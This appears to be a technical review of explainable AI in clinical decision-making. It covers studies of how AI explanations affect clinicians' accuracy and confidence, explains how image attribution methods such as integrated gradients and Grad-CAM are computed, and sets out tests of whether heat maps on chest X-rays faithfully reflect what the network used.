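*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of clinicians' insulin doses, using the dose chosen by three specialists as the reference. Eight clinicians, four of them with no more than three years' experience, chose doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They first worked alone, then with a dose recommended by a neural network, and finally with the recommended dose and an explanation. At least a week passed between rounds.

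The average error fell from 1.14 units of insulin to 1.01 when clinicians saw the recommended dose, and to 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The total improvement was significant, but neither step was significant alone. The explanation reduced the error by only 0.12 units, which is less than the half or whole units in which most insulin pens measure doses. That reduction may partly reflect practice, because the clinicians always saw the explained version last and had already judged the same patients twice.

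Confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. Both junior and senior clinicians became more confident, but only the juniors became significantly more accurate, while the seniors' decisions were about as good as before.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger experiment outside medicine. In it, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The models were boosted trees and logistic regression. None of the eight versions of Shapley values made the reviewers more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard computer tests of the explanations, including tests of faithfulness, did not predict which ones people would find clear or useful. Fraud analysts are not clinicians, but the models and explanations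 in this experiment are closer to those of a tree-based risk score than the ones in the insulin study are.

Many clinical studies cannot isolate the effect of an explanation because they compare a complete system with no system. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), eight nephrology clinicians were 10% more accurate with a system that showed both predictions and explanations. The difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.619), and even a clear improvement could have come from the predictions alone.

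Another weakness of the insulin explanations is that He and colleagues adjusted them towards what doctors expected. They started with an extension of Shapley values that also measures interactions, then added medical rules. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 and the blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation gave this combination a negative effect on the next dose. The team considered this medically wrong, and the added rule made the effect positive. But the rule changed only the explanation, not the network, so if the network had learned to lower the dose in such cases, the corrected explanation would hide a dangerous error.

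After these changes, specialists judged 74.3% of explanation items fully correct, up from 52.5%. These judgments measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithfully they describe the model.

The team also tested whether clinicians considered the content of an explanation. For ten cases, the software shuffled the variables and their contributions, and experts checked that the results made no medical sense. The clinicians saw these explanations next to the network's usual dose recommendations, without knowing that anything was wrong. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors.

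The decline with shuffled explanations is evidence that clinicians read them, since clinicians who ignored the content would have done equally well with real and shuffled ones. It also means that a bad explanation can make good advice less helpful. But the study used only ten cases. Its benefit score also combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the decline could mean only that the doctors became less confident, which is reasonable when an explanation makes no sense.

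### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Developers often hope that an explanation will help doctors notice when the advice is wrong. A team at Imperial College London tested this with 38 intensive care doctors, using a patient mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's recommendations, and the doctor could change the prescription. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

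*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system had been about to carry them out automatically. They would have either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. Each doctor then had one unsafe case in which the nurse argued against their decision, and two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted the unsafe dose.

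The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important variables, and the three most influential training cases. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The whole AI screen drew an average of 704 fixations when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe. Fixations on each explanation rose from 75 to 94, but the difference was not significant.

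Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to rescue doctors from bad advice. That conclusion is reasonable for this display, but the experiment could not have shown much benefit. It included only 19 doctors, too few to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. It had no group without explanations, so nobody knows how many unsafe doses doctors would have stopped without them. For each patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they contained no clue that a particular dose was wrong. The unsafe doses were also so extreme that most doctors could recognise them from their own training. An explanation would be more valuable for a recommendation that was only slightly wrong.

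In the study, doctors gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of the four types of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at them. Asking doctors only whether they find an explanation useful may therefore be a poor way to learn whether they use it.

### Why explanations help in some studies and not in others

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This tally counts small and large studies equally, and some of the six that showed no difference may have been too small to detect an effect.

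Most of the evidence is also about other kinds of software. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, and only two used traditional machine learning, the category that includes tree ensembles. Twelve studies used simulated AI advice, and only two took place in real clinical settings. The review counted anything designed to clarify the AI's decisions as an explanation, so the 13 studies did not all test the same kind of explanation.

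Much of the variation in results probably comes from the mixture of correct and incorrect advice. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. In two, they made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, and in two they reduced trust when the advice was incorrect.

The same explanation could produce all three results. For example, suppose a doctor and the software disagree about 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. With an explanation, the doctor accepts the software's advice 60% of the time instead of 40%, whether or not the advice is correct.

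| Cases in which the software is right | Extra correct decisions | Extra wrong decisions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 14 | 6 | +8 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 6 | 14 | −8 |

The explanation is equally persuasive in every row. To reliably improve decisions, it would have to increase acceptance more when the software is right than when it is wrong.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the doctor's skill. When an expert disagrees with the software, the software is more likely to be wrong, so an explanation that simply persuades is more likely to do harm. Jackson and colleagues found that experts generally trusted AI advice less, and in two studies experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. In another study, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians. Experts may be better at recognising a poor explanation, which would also fit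 the insulin study, where the shuffled explanations did the most harm to junior doctors.

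## How heat maps are computed from a CNN

A grey-scale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels gives a CNN 50,176 inputs, and a single pixel means nothing to a clinician, so a ranked list of inputs, which works for a ward score, is no use here. Instead, software gives each pixel or region an attribution and shows the attributions as colour over the image. Most heat maps look similar, but the colour can represent several different quantities.

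### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest heat map shows the gradient of the score at each pixel:

gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Here f(x) is the network's score for a diagnosis and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The software runs the network once, then works backwards from the score to the pixels to compute all 50,176 gradients in one pass. A large gradient means making the pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the score a lot.

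A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If x measured the haze in a lung, a patient with x = 2 would have a score due entirely to haze, but the gradient would be zero because slightly more or less haze would change nothing. This problem, known as saturation, can leave a lesion blank on the heat maps of the X-rays that the network scores highest.

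Gradient maps are also noisy and look like static, because the gradient can jump from one pixel to the next. According to Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, such maps are so noisy that in practice they do not distinguish one label from another. The maps for pneumonia and a collapsed lung on the same X-ray may look much alike.

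SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over n copies of the image, each with different random noise εₖ of standard deviation σ added to its pixels:

SGᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + εₖ) / ∂xᵢ

Some software averages the absolute values of the gradients instead. A pixel whose gradient is +0.3 in half of the copies and −0.3 in the other half scores 0.3 rather than 0. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, but the absolute average is not the gradient of any such function.

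More noise makes a SmoothGrad map more stable but less faithful to the network it is supposed to explain. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) trained networks on separate halves of an image collection and compared their maps for the same picture. With more smoothing, the maps from different networks were more similar to each other but less similar to the original gradients. Ye and Farnia suggest light smoothing for finding out why a network made an error and heavier smoothing for learning about the subject matter. A radiologist reading one patient's X-ray has the first kind of question, so a cleaner-looking map is not necessarily better.

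### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by starting from a baseline image x′ that stands for "nothing there", often a black one. The software blends the baseline gradually into the real image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

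In the haze example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole score.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. If the network gives the X-ray 0.80 and the black image 0.05, the pixel attributions add up to 0.75. The software approximates the integral with a finite number of blended images, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to come within 5%. Users can check the approximation by adding up the attributions. If the sum is far from 0.75, the software needs more blended images.

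Any smooth path from the baseline to the image gives the same total, but different paths divide it differently among the pixels, so a correct total does not show that the division is right. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path as the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, a method can also average over several paths, as Shapley values do. Suppose two findings have values of 1 and 3, both are 0 in the baseline, and the score equals the smaller value. Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to the smaller finding, because only that finding limits the score along the path. Shapley values give each finding 0.5, because neither raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

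Their broader claim that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind does not hold as originally stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples, and prove uniqueness under four revised sets of conditions. All of these results assume the baseline has already been chosen, but on an X-ray that choice can change even the sign of an attribution.

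### Black, blurred and average baselines on an X-ray

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and shows up as a dark area. Suppose one pixel in that area has a brightness of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the pneumothorax score has an average gradient of −0.01 with respect to that brightness, so darkening the pixel raises the score. The gradient would vary with the path, but keeping it fixed isolates the effect of the baseline.

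With a black baseline, the pixel's attribution is 0.05 × −0.01 = −0.0005. This is close to zero and has the wrong sign, since the darkness is evidence for the diagnosis. A white baseline gives −0.95 × −0.01 = +0.0095, and a baseline that shows healthy lung at a brightness of 0.35 gives +0.003.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on how Sundararajan and colleagues interpreted an early medical example. They used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The attributions were positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, which they took to mean that the network focused on the boundaries. But if a lesion is dark and its darkness raises the score, a black baseline produces negative values inside it anyway.

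Using a blurred copy of the X-ray as the baseline avoids a fixed colour but introduces another bias. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that pixels similar to their neighbours get little credit because blurring hardly changes them. The middle of a large pneumothorax would stay faint on the heat map, while its edge and the edges of the ribs could stand out. An average of many normal X-rays has a realistic brightness, but its ribs and heart do not line up with the patient's, and every mismatch can receive credit.

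Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, compared these baselines on 263 X-rays with an outlined pneumothorax. They also trained a generative model to produce a healthy version of each patient's X-ray and used that as a baseline.

| Baseline | Share of the attribution outside the outline | Overlap score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
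| Black | 92% | 0.12 |
| White | 90% | 0.15 |
| Blurred copy | 87% | 0.14 |
| Average of normal X-rays | 91% | 0.11 |
| Generated healthy version | 85% | 0.15 |

The generated baseline did slightly better than the others, but with every baseline at least 85% of the attribution fell outside the pneumothorax. The heat maps may have been wrong, or they may have correctly shown that the network relied on something else, such as the drain that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Overlap with an outline measures plausibility, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The network was a transformer, so the percentages may not carry over to CNNs, although the formula is the same for both.

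A generated baseline also makes the explanation depend on a second model. On the distance measure Geiger and colleagues used, real X-rays with a pneumothorax were 414 from healthy ones, while two groups of real healthy X-rays were 21 apart. The generated "healthy" versions were still 348 from real healthy X-rays, so they closed only a small part of the gap.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the network's last feature maps instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer because its maps respond to complex features but still record roughly where in the image each feature is. The software first computes the gradient of the score y with respect to every cell of every map. For each map Aᵏ, it averages the gradients over the map's Z cells to get a single weight:

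αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Finally, it rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the X-ray by interpolating between cells, and adds the colour.

A network with two feature maps of two by two cells is small enough to work through. Semicolons separate the rows.

| Step | Result |
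|---|---|
| First feature map, weight 0.5 | [2, 0; 0, 0] |
| Second feature map, weight −0.5 | [0, 0; 0, 2] |
| Weighted sum | [1, 0; 0, −1] |
| After removing negative values | [1, 0; 0, 0] |

The heat map shows only a bright top left corner, although the bottom right corner counts just as strongly against the diagnosis. If the network averages its final maps, as DenseNet-121 does, and has no constant term, the cells of the weighted sum add up to the score. Here the score is 1 − 1 = 0, which converts to a probability of 50%. A second patient with the same top left corner and an empty second map would get the same heat map, but a score of 1 and a probability of 73%.

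Because of the rescaling, a radiologist also can't judge from the colours how strong the evidence is. If the first map contained 0.2 instead of 2 and the second were empty, the weighted sum would be only 0.1 and the probability 52%, but the corner would be just as bright.

Removing negative values made sense for the everyday photographs that Selvaraju and colleagues used. In these, a region that counts against "cat" often contains a dog, and the maps located objects less well when such regions were kept. This reasoning applies less to an X-ray network that scores one diagnosis. A sharp, clear angle between the diaphragm and the ribs is evidence against fluid in the chest, and a radiologist might want to know that it lowered the network's score. Developers could display the negative values in a second colour without extra computation.

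### Why the map cannot outline a small nodule

The final maps of DenseNet-121 have 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the patient, that square is 5 cm wide. A nodule 1 cm across is about six pixels wide and fills about 3% of the square. Grad-CAM gives the square only one value, whether the nodule lies in its centre or its corner.

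Enlargement makes the map look more precise than it is. Interpolation turns a single active cell from an obvious block into a smooth blob that fades to nothing about 5 cm from its centre. The blob's shape comes from the interpolation, but a radiologist could easily mistake its outline for that of a lesion. The blob's position is also uncertain, because each cell in the last layer depends on a much larger area of the X-ray than the square beneath it.

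A finer grid helps somewhat. VGG, an older network design, has a final grid of 14 by 14, which halves the width of each cell. Feeding DenseNet-121 an image of 1,024 pixels would give 32 by 32 cells, each about 1.1 cm wide, but would take much more computation. The software can also take the maps from an earlier layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that such maps distinguish less well between labels.

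### What Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM change

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) changes the weights, mainly to handle images that contain several examples of the same thing, such as nodules in both lungs. As Dagnaw and colleagues set out, it discards negative gradients and then takes a weighted sum of the rest, with factors that depend on second and third derivatives of the score:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aᵏᵢⱼ × max(0, ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

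In a network whose last step is linear, those higher derivatives are zero, so the software uses the exponential of the score instead. The factor a then simplifies to 1 / (2 + g × S), where g is the gradient and S is the sum of the map's cells. If two maps both have a gradient of 0.5 but their sums are 8 and 2, their factors are 1/6 and 1/3. The fainter map gets twice the weight, so a second, smaller nodule is more likely to show up.

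The drawback of Grad-CAM++ is that it weights the two maps differently, although the network gives them equal weight. Before it removes negative values, plain Grad-CAM divides the score of such a network exactly. Grad-CAM++ gives up this property to make small findings more visible. It also doesn't reveal hidden counter-evidence. In the two-by-two example, the second map has a negative gradient, so its weight becomes zero and the heat map stays the same. Grad-CAM++ doesn't make the grid finer either, and Dagnaw and colleagues warn that its higher derivatives can be numerically unstable.

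HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin introduced, corrects a different fault. Averaging the gradients over a whole map can light up places that had no effect on the score. Suppose a feature map is [2, 0; 0, 2] and its gradients are [2, 0; 0, 0], so that only the top left cell matters. The average gradient is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives [1, 0; 0, 1], with both corners equally bright. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

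L = Σₖ (∂y / ∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The result here, [4, 0; 0, 0], is correct. Draelos and Carin prove that if a single layer of weights connects the last feature maps to the score, the cells of this map are exactly the terms the network adds up to compute the score. The proof applies to cells of the final grid, not pixels, so a highlighted cell may still reflect something in a neighbouring part of the X-ray.

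The correction makes no difference for many medical networks. Standard DenseNets and ResNets average their final feature maps, which makes the gradient the same in every cell of a map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heat maps at the last layer. Draelos and Carin had to remove the averaging step from these networks to compare the two methods. Neither method has a guarantee for networks that end in several layers of weights.

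When the methods differ, the consequences can be serious. Draelos and Carin applied both methods to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In their examples of two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the chest wall. A radiologist who saw the Grad-CAM heat map could have rejected a sound prediction.

People may still prefer the less faithful map. Draelos and Carin showed crowdworkers 250 pairs of maps for everyday photographs. For most types of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and better focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the objects' true outlines. For one network, the overlap was 31.8%, against 29.1% for the more faithful map. But Draelos and Carin argue against using overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network relies on something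 outside the object, a faithful map will overlap poorly with the outline. The same objection applies to the pneumothorax comparison.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

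Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ ) Rⱼ,  zᵢⱼ = xᵢ wᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

The rule produces extreme values when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives inputs of 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the inputs get relevances of 30 and −29. To reduce this effect, the ε-rule adds a small constant to the sum in the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the relevances become 15 and −14.5, which are less extreme but add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so half of the relevance is lost. Another option, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions.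 Developers often use different rules in different layers because the maps look better or perform better in tests, so two maps labelled "LRP" may be calculated differently.

Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference image, so its attributions depend on the reference. The software runs the network on both images and records how much each neuron's output differs. It then works backwards through the network, replacing each neuron's gradient with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. In the haze example, with a reference of 0, going from 0 to 2 in one step changes the output by 1, so the haze gets an attribution of 1 even though the gradient at 2 is zero. The attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the reference's score. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass instead of the 20 to 300 that integrated gradients needs.

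LRP and DeepLIFT can each give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks that both calculate max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) for positive inputs. One subtracts the 1 at the end, and the other subtracts it from x₁ at the start. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of the first network, but 2 and −1 to those of the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

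Sarpong and Commey's comparison table lists both methods as consistent across such networks under their standard rules, but the counterexample shows that they are not always consistent. This problem could arise in a real product, because engineers often merge neighbouring layers to make a finished network run faster. Merging leaves every score unchanged but could change the heat map.

### Covering parts of the image

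Occlusion needs no gradients. The software covers one patch of the X-ray, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

φ(patch) = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

The method then moves the patch and repeats the measurement. For the pneumonia network that relied on a metal marker, covering the marker lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.35, so the marker would get a value of 0.45, while the hazy area in the lung would get 0.02. This drop in score is easy to explain to a clinician, more so than what the other methods compute.

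The computing time depends on the number of patch positions, because the network runs once for each. A 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 × 27 = 729 positions on a 224-pixel image and 16,129 on a 1,024-pixel image. A larger patch needs fewer runs but gives a coarser map.

Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and the network scores the X-ray 0.90. Covering either lung lowers the score only to 0.88, but covering both lowers it to 0.10. Occlusion assigns each lung an importance of only 0.02, so the heat map is almost blank.

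RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) avoids this by covering many random parts of the image at once. For each pixel, it averages the scores of the masked images in which that pixel remained visible:

RISEᵢ = (1 / Np) Σₙ f(x with mask n) × zᵢₙ

N is the number of masks, p is the chance that a pixel stays visible, and zᵢₙ is 1 if mask n leaves pixel i visible and 0 otherwise. If each lung in the example is visible half of the time, independently of the other, the average score with the left lung visible is 0.89, and likewise for the right. RISE gives a pixel that has no effect the overall average, 0.69, rather than zero, so both lungs stand out only relative to the background. RISE may need thousands of masks to average out the random variation, and large, soft-edged masks blur small findings.

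SHAP values for images average over combinations of covered regions in the same way as for clinical variables. In the two-lung example, each side adds 0.78 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so each gets 0.40. Calculating values for single pixels is impractical because one ordering of 50,176 pixels takes 50,176 runs of the network. Software usually divides the image into perhaps 50 regions instead, but these still have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so it estimates the values from a sample. CNNs have no exact shortcut like TreeSHAP. Two faster approximations, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, use the calculations of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, respectively, with many reference images.

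All of these masking methods run the network on images that no scanner would produce. A black square over the lung may resemble trapped air, and a white one may resemble pneumonia, so the score can change because of the square rather than what it covers. Dagnaw and colleagues single out medical images as a case where constant-coloured patches distort the result. Blurring the region instead looks more natural but removes only fine detail, which leaves a large opacity mostly intact. A generative model can fill the gap with plausible tissue, but the heat map then also depends on what that model tends to generate.

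### Which methods need access to the network

| Method | What the colour measures | What the software needs | Computation for one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a tiny change in brightness | Gradients at the pixels | 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | The same, averaged over noisy copies | Gradients at the pixels | 1 backward pass per copy |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in score from a baseline | Gradients at the pixels | 20 to 300 backward passes |
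| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM | Weighted activity in the last feature maps | Feature maps and their gradients | 1 backward pass |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | Share of the score, or of its change from a reference | Weights and outputs of every layer | 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion | Fall in the score when a patch is covered | Scores only | 1 run per position |
| RISE | Average score when a pixel is visible | Scores only | Often thousands of runs |
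| Image SHAP by region | Average effect of uncovering a region | Scores only | Often hundreds or thousands of runs |

A manufacturer can use any of these methods on its own CNN. A hospital that sees only the output of a commercial product can use just the last three, and only if the software accepts altered images and reports a number instead of a yes or no. Those three also work on transformers, on tree ensembles (by replacing variables instead of pixels) and on the averaged score of several networks. The gradient methods do not work on trees, and Grad-CAM also needs feature maps laid out like the image.

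## Do heat maps show what the network used?

Software can compute a heat map for any network and any X-ray, even if the network has learned nothing. Getting a heat map, even a convincing one, is therefore no evidence that it shows what the network used. Researchers have checked heat maps with five kinds of test, and a pass means something different in each.

| Test | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
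|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a radiologist's outline | The map highlights the place a radiologist would choose | The network may have used something else |
| Change when the weights are randomised | The map depends on what the network learned | It may depend on it in a misleading way |
| Agreement between retrained networks | The map is stable | It may follow the image more than the network |
| Response to altered images | The map and the score changed together in the cases tried | They may come apart in other cases |
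| Recovery of a feature known to drive the prediction | The map found the evidence in that task | It may fail on other tasks or other kinds of image |

### Overlap with an outline

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the first three tests to eight methods. They trained two common CNN designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, on public chest X-rays with an outline around each pneumothorax or a box around each pneumonia. Five of the methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, and Grad-CAM. The other three were guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network; Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the guided backpropagation map with Grad-CAM's; and XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole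 regions of the image.

The overlap score is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for counting a pixel as highlighted varies. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (the worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
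| Average of the outlines or boxes from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (the best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| A network trained to draw the outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row is the most damaging because it comes from a single picture used for every patient, and only XRAI clearly beat it. Arun and colleagues advise developers who want to show where an abnormality is to train a network for that purpose, which is sound advice whether or not the heat maps are faithful.

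In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods on ten kinds of chest abnormality, using a set of radiologists' outlines called CheXlocalize. They mainly measured overlap, which is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area covered by either. They scored other radiologists the same way to set a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap was on average 24.0% below the radiologists', and it did worst on lung lesions.

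Grad-CAM's coarse grid could explain much of its trouble with lesions. A nodule 1 cm across fills only about 3% of a cell in a 7 by 7 grid, so even a single bright cell in the right place would score only 0.03. The maps in that study came from ensembles of 30 CNNs. Averaging over many networks tends to remove the quirks of each, so the map from a product with only one network may well be worse.

Scans with many slices are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional CNN without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core.

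These results do not establish whether the maps are faithful. As with the pneumothorax maps that Geiger and colleagues compared, a low overlap may mean that the map is wrong, or that the network relied on something outside the outline, such as a chest drain. Overlap may also be low when both the map and the network are sound. A network could recognise a pneumothorax from the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung, whereas the outline encloses the whole pocket of air. If the line fills 5% of the pocket, a perfect map of it would score 0.05 on Saporta's measure. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily tell whether the model or the method caused the poor results.

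### Randomising the weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no outlines. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, which erases everything it has learned, so a map that explained the trained network should change completely. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise cases instead of learning the signs of a disease. The maps from several popular methods hardly changed.

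Arun and colleagues repeated the first check on X-rays. They randomised InceptionV3 one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with nothing in common. They used the similarity between maps for different X-rays as the pass mark. For example, if that similarity is 0.40 and the map from a fully randomised network has a similarity of 0.60 to the original, the method fails, because randomising the network changed the map less than switching to another X-ray would.

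Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, which had the best overlap, failed on both. A likely reason is that XRAI takes the borders of its regions from the X-ray, so the ribs and lungs shape the map regardless of what the network has learned. SmoothGrad passed on pneumonia, but its maps from a randomised network overlapped the boxes better than its maps from the trained one.

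The result also depends on how much of the network the tester randomises. In the 2018 test, guided backpropagation did badly because its maps barely changed when only the later layers were randomised. It passed on both of Arun's datasets, where the maps were judged after every layer had been randomised.

Failing this test counts against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favor. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because new weights would produce new dots.

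### Agreement between retrained networks

To measure stability, Arun and colleagues trained InceptionV3 twice and compared the two networks' maps for the same X-ray. They also compared InceptionV3's maps with DenseNet-121's. For pneumothorax, the similarity between the two InceptionV3 networks' maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. The similarity between two networks trained to draw outlines was 0.976.

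That last comparison is unfair to the heat maps. Two networks that have learned to draw the same outlines must produce similar pictures if both work well, but faithful heat maps of two classifiers should differ if the classifiers rely on different parts of the X-ray. Pixel-by-pixel similarity also penalises noise heavily. Ye and Farnia's experiments showed that smoothing can raise the agreement between networks' maps while making each map less faithful.

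The table gives the results on all four criteria, with pneumothorax first and pneumonia second. In the two agreement columns, a pass means a similarity above 0.5.

| Method | Beats the average outline | Changes with random weights | Agrees with a retrained copy | Agrees with another design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
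| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |

No method passed every test on either dataset. XRAI's maps agreed closely between networks but depended little on the weights, as one would expect if they mostly followed the image. Integrated gradients failed every test even though its attributions always add up to the change in the score, so this property evidently does not prevent a map from looking like noise.

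### Altered X-rays

A heat map should change when the network's answer changes and stay the same when it doesn't. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2023), Zhang, Chao and colleagues tried to make seven methods, most of them the same as Arun's, fail both requirements. They used a technique from adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm searches for pixel changes that are too small to notice but push the network's output in a chosen direction.

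Their first search reversed the network's answer while keeping the heat map similar. For one patient, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps' similarity to the originals stayed above 0.76. Across the 202 test X-rays and five findings, the networks' score for separating patients with a finding from those without it fell from 0.88 to 0.01, where 0.5 is chance. In almost every pair of one patient with a finding and one without, the networks now ranked the patient without it as more likely to have it, though the maps looked much as before.

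The opposite search kept the answer the same while changing the map to look more like a square in the top right corner of the picture. The networks still scored 0.88. The maps' average similarity to the originals dropped to 0.51 or less, while their similarity to the square reached 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 for every other method.

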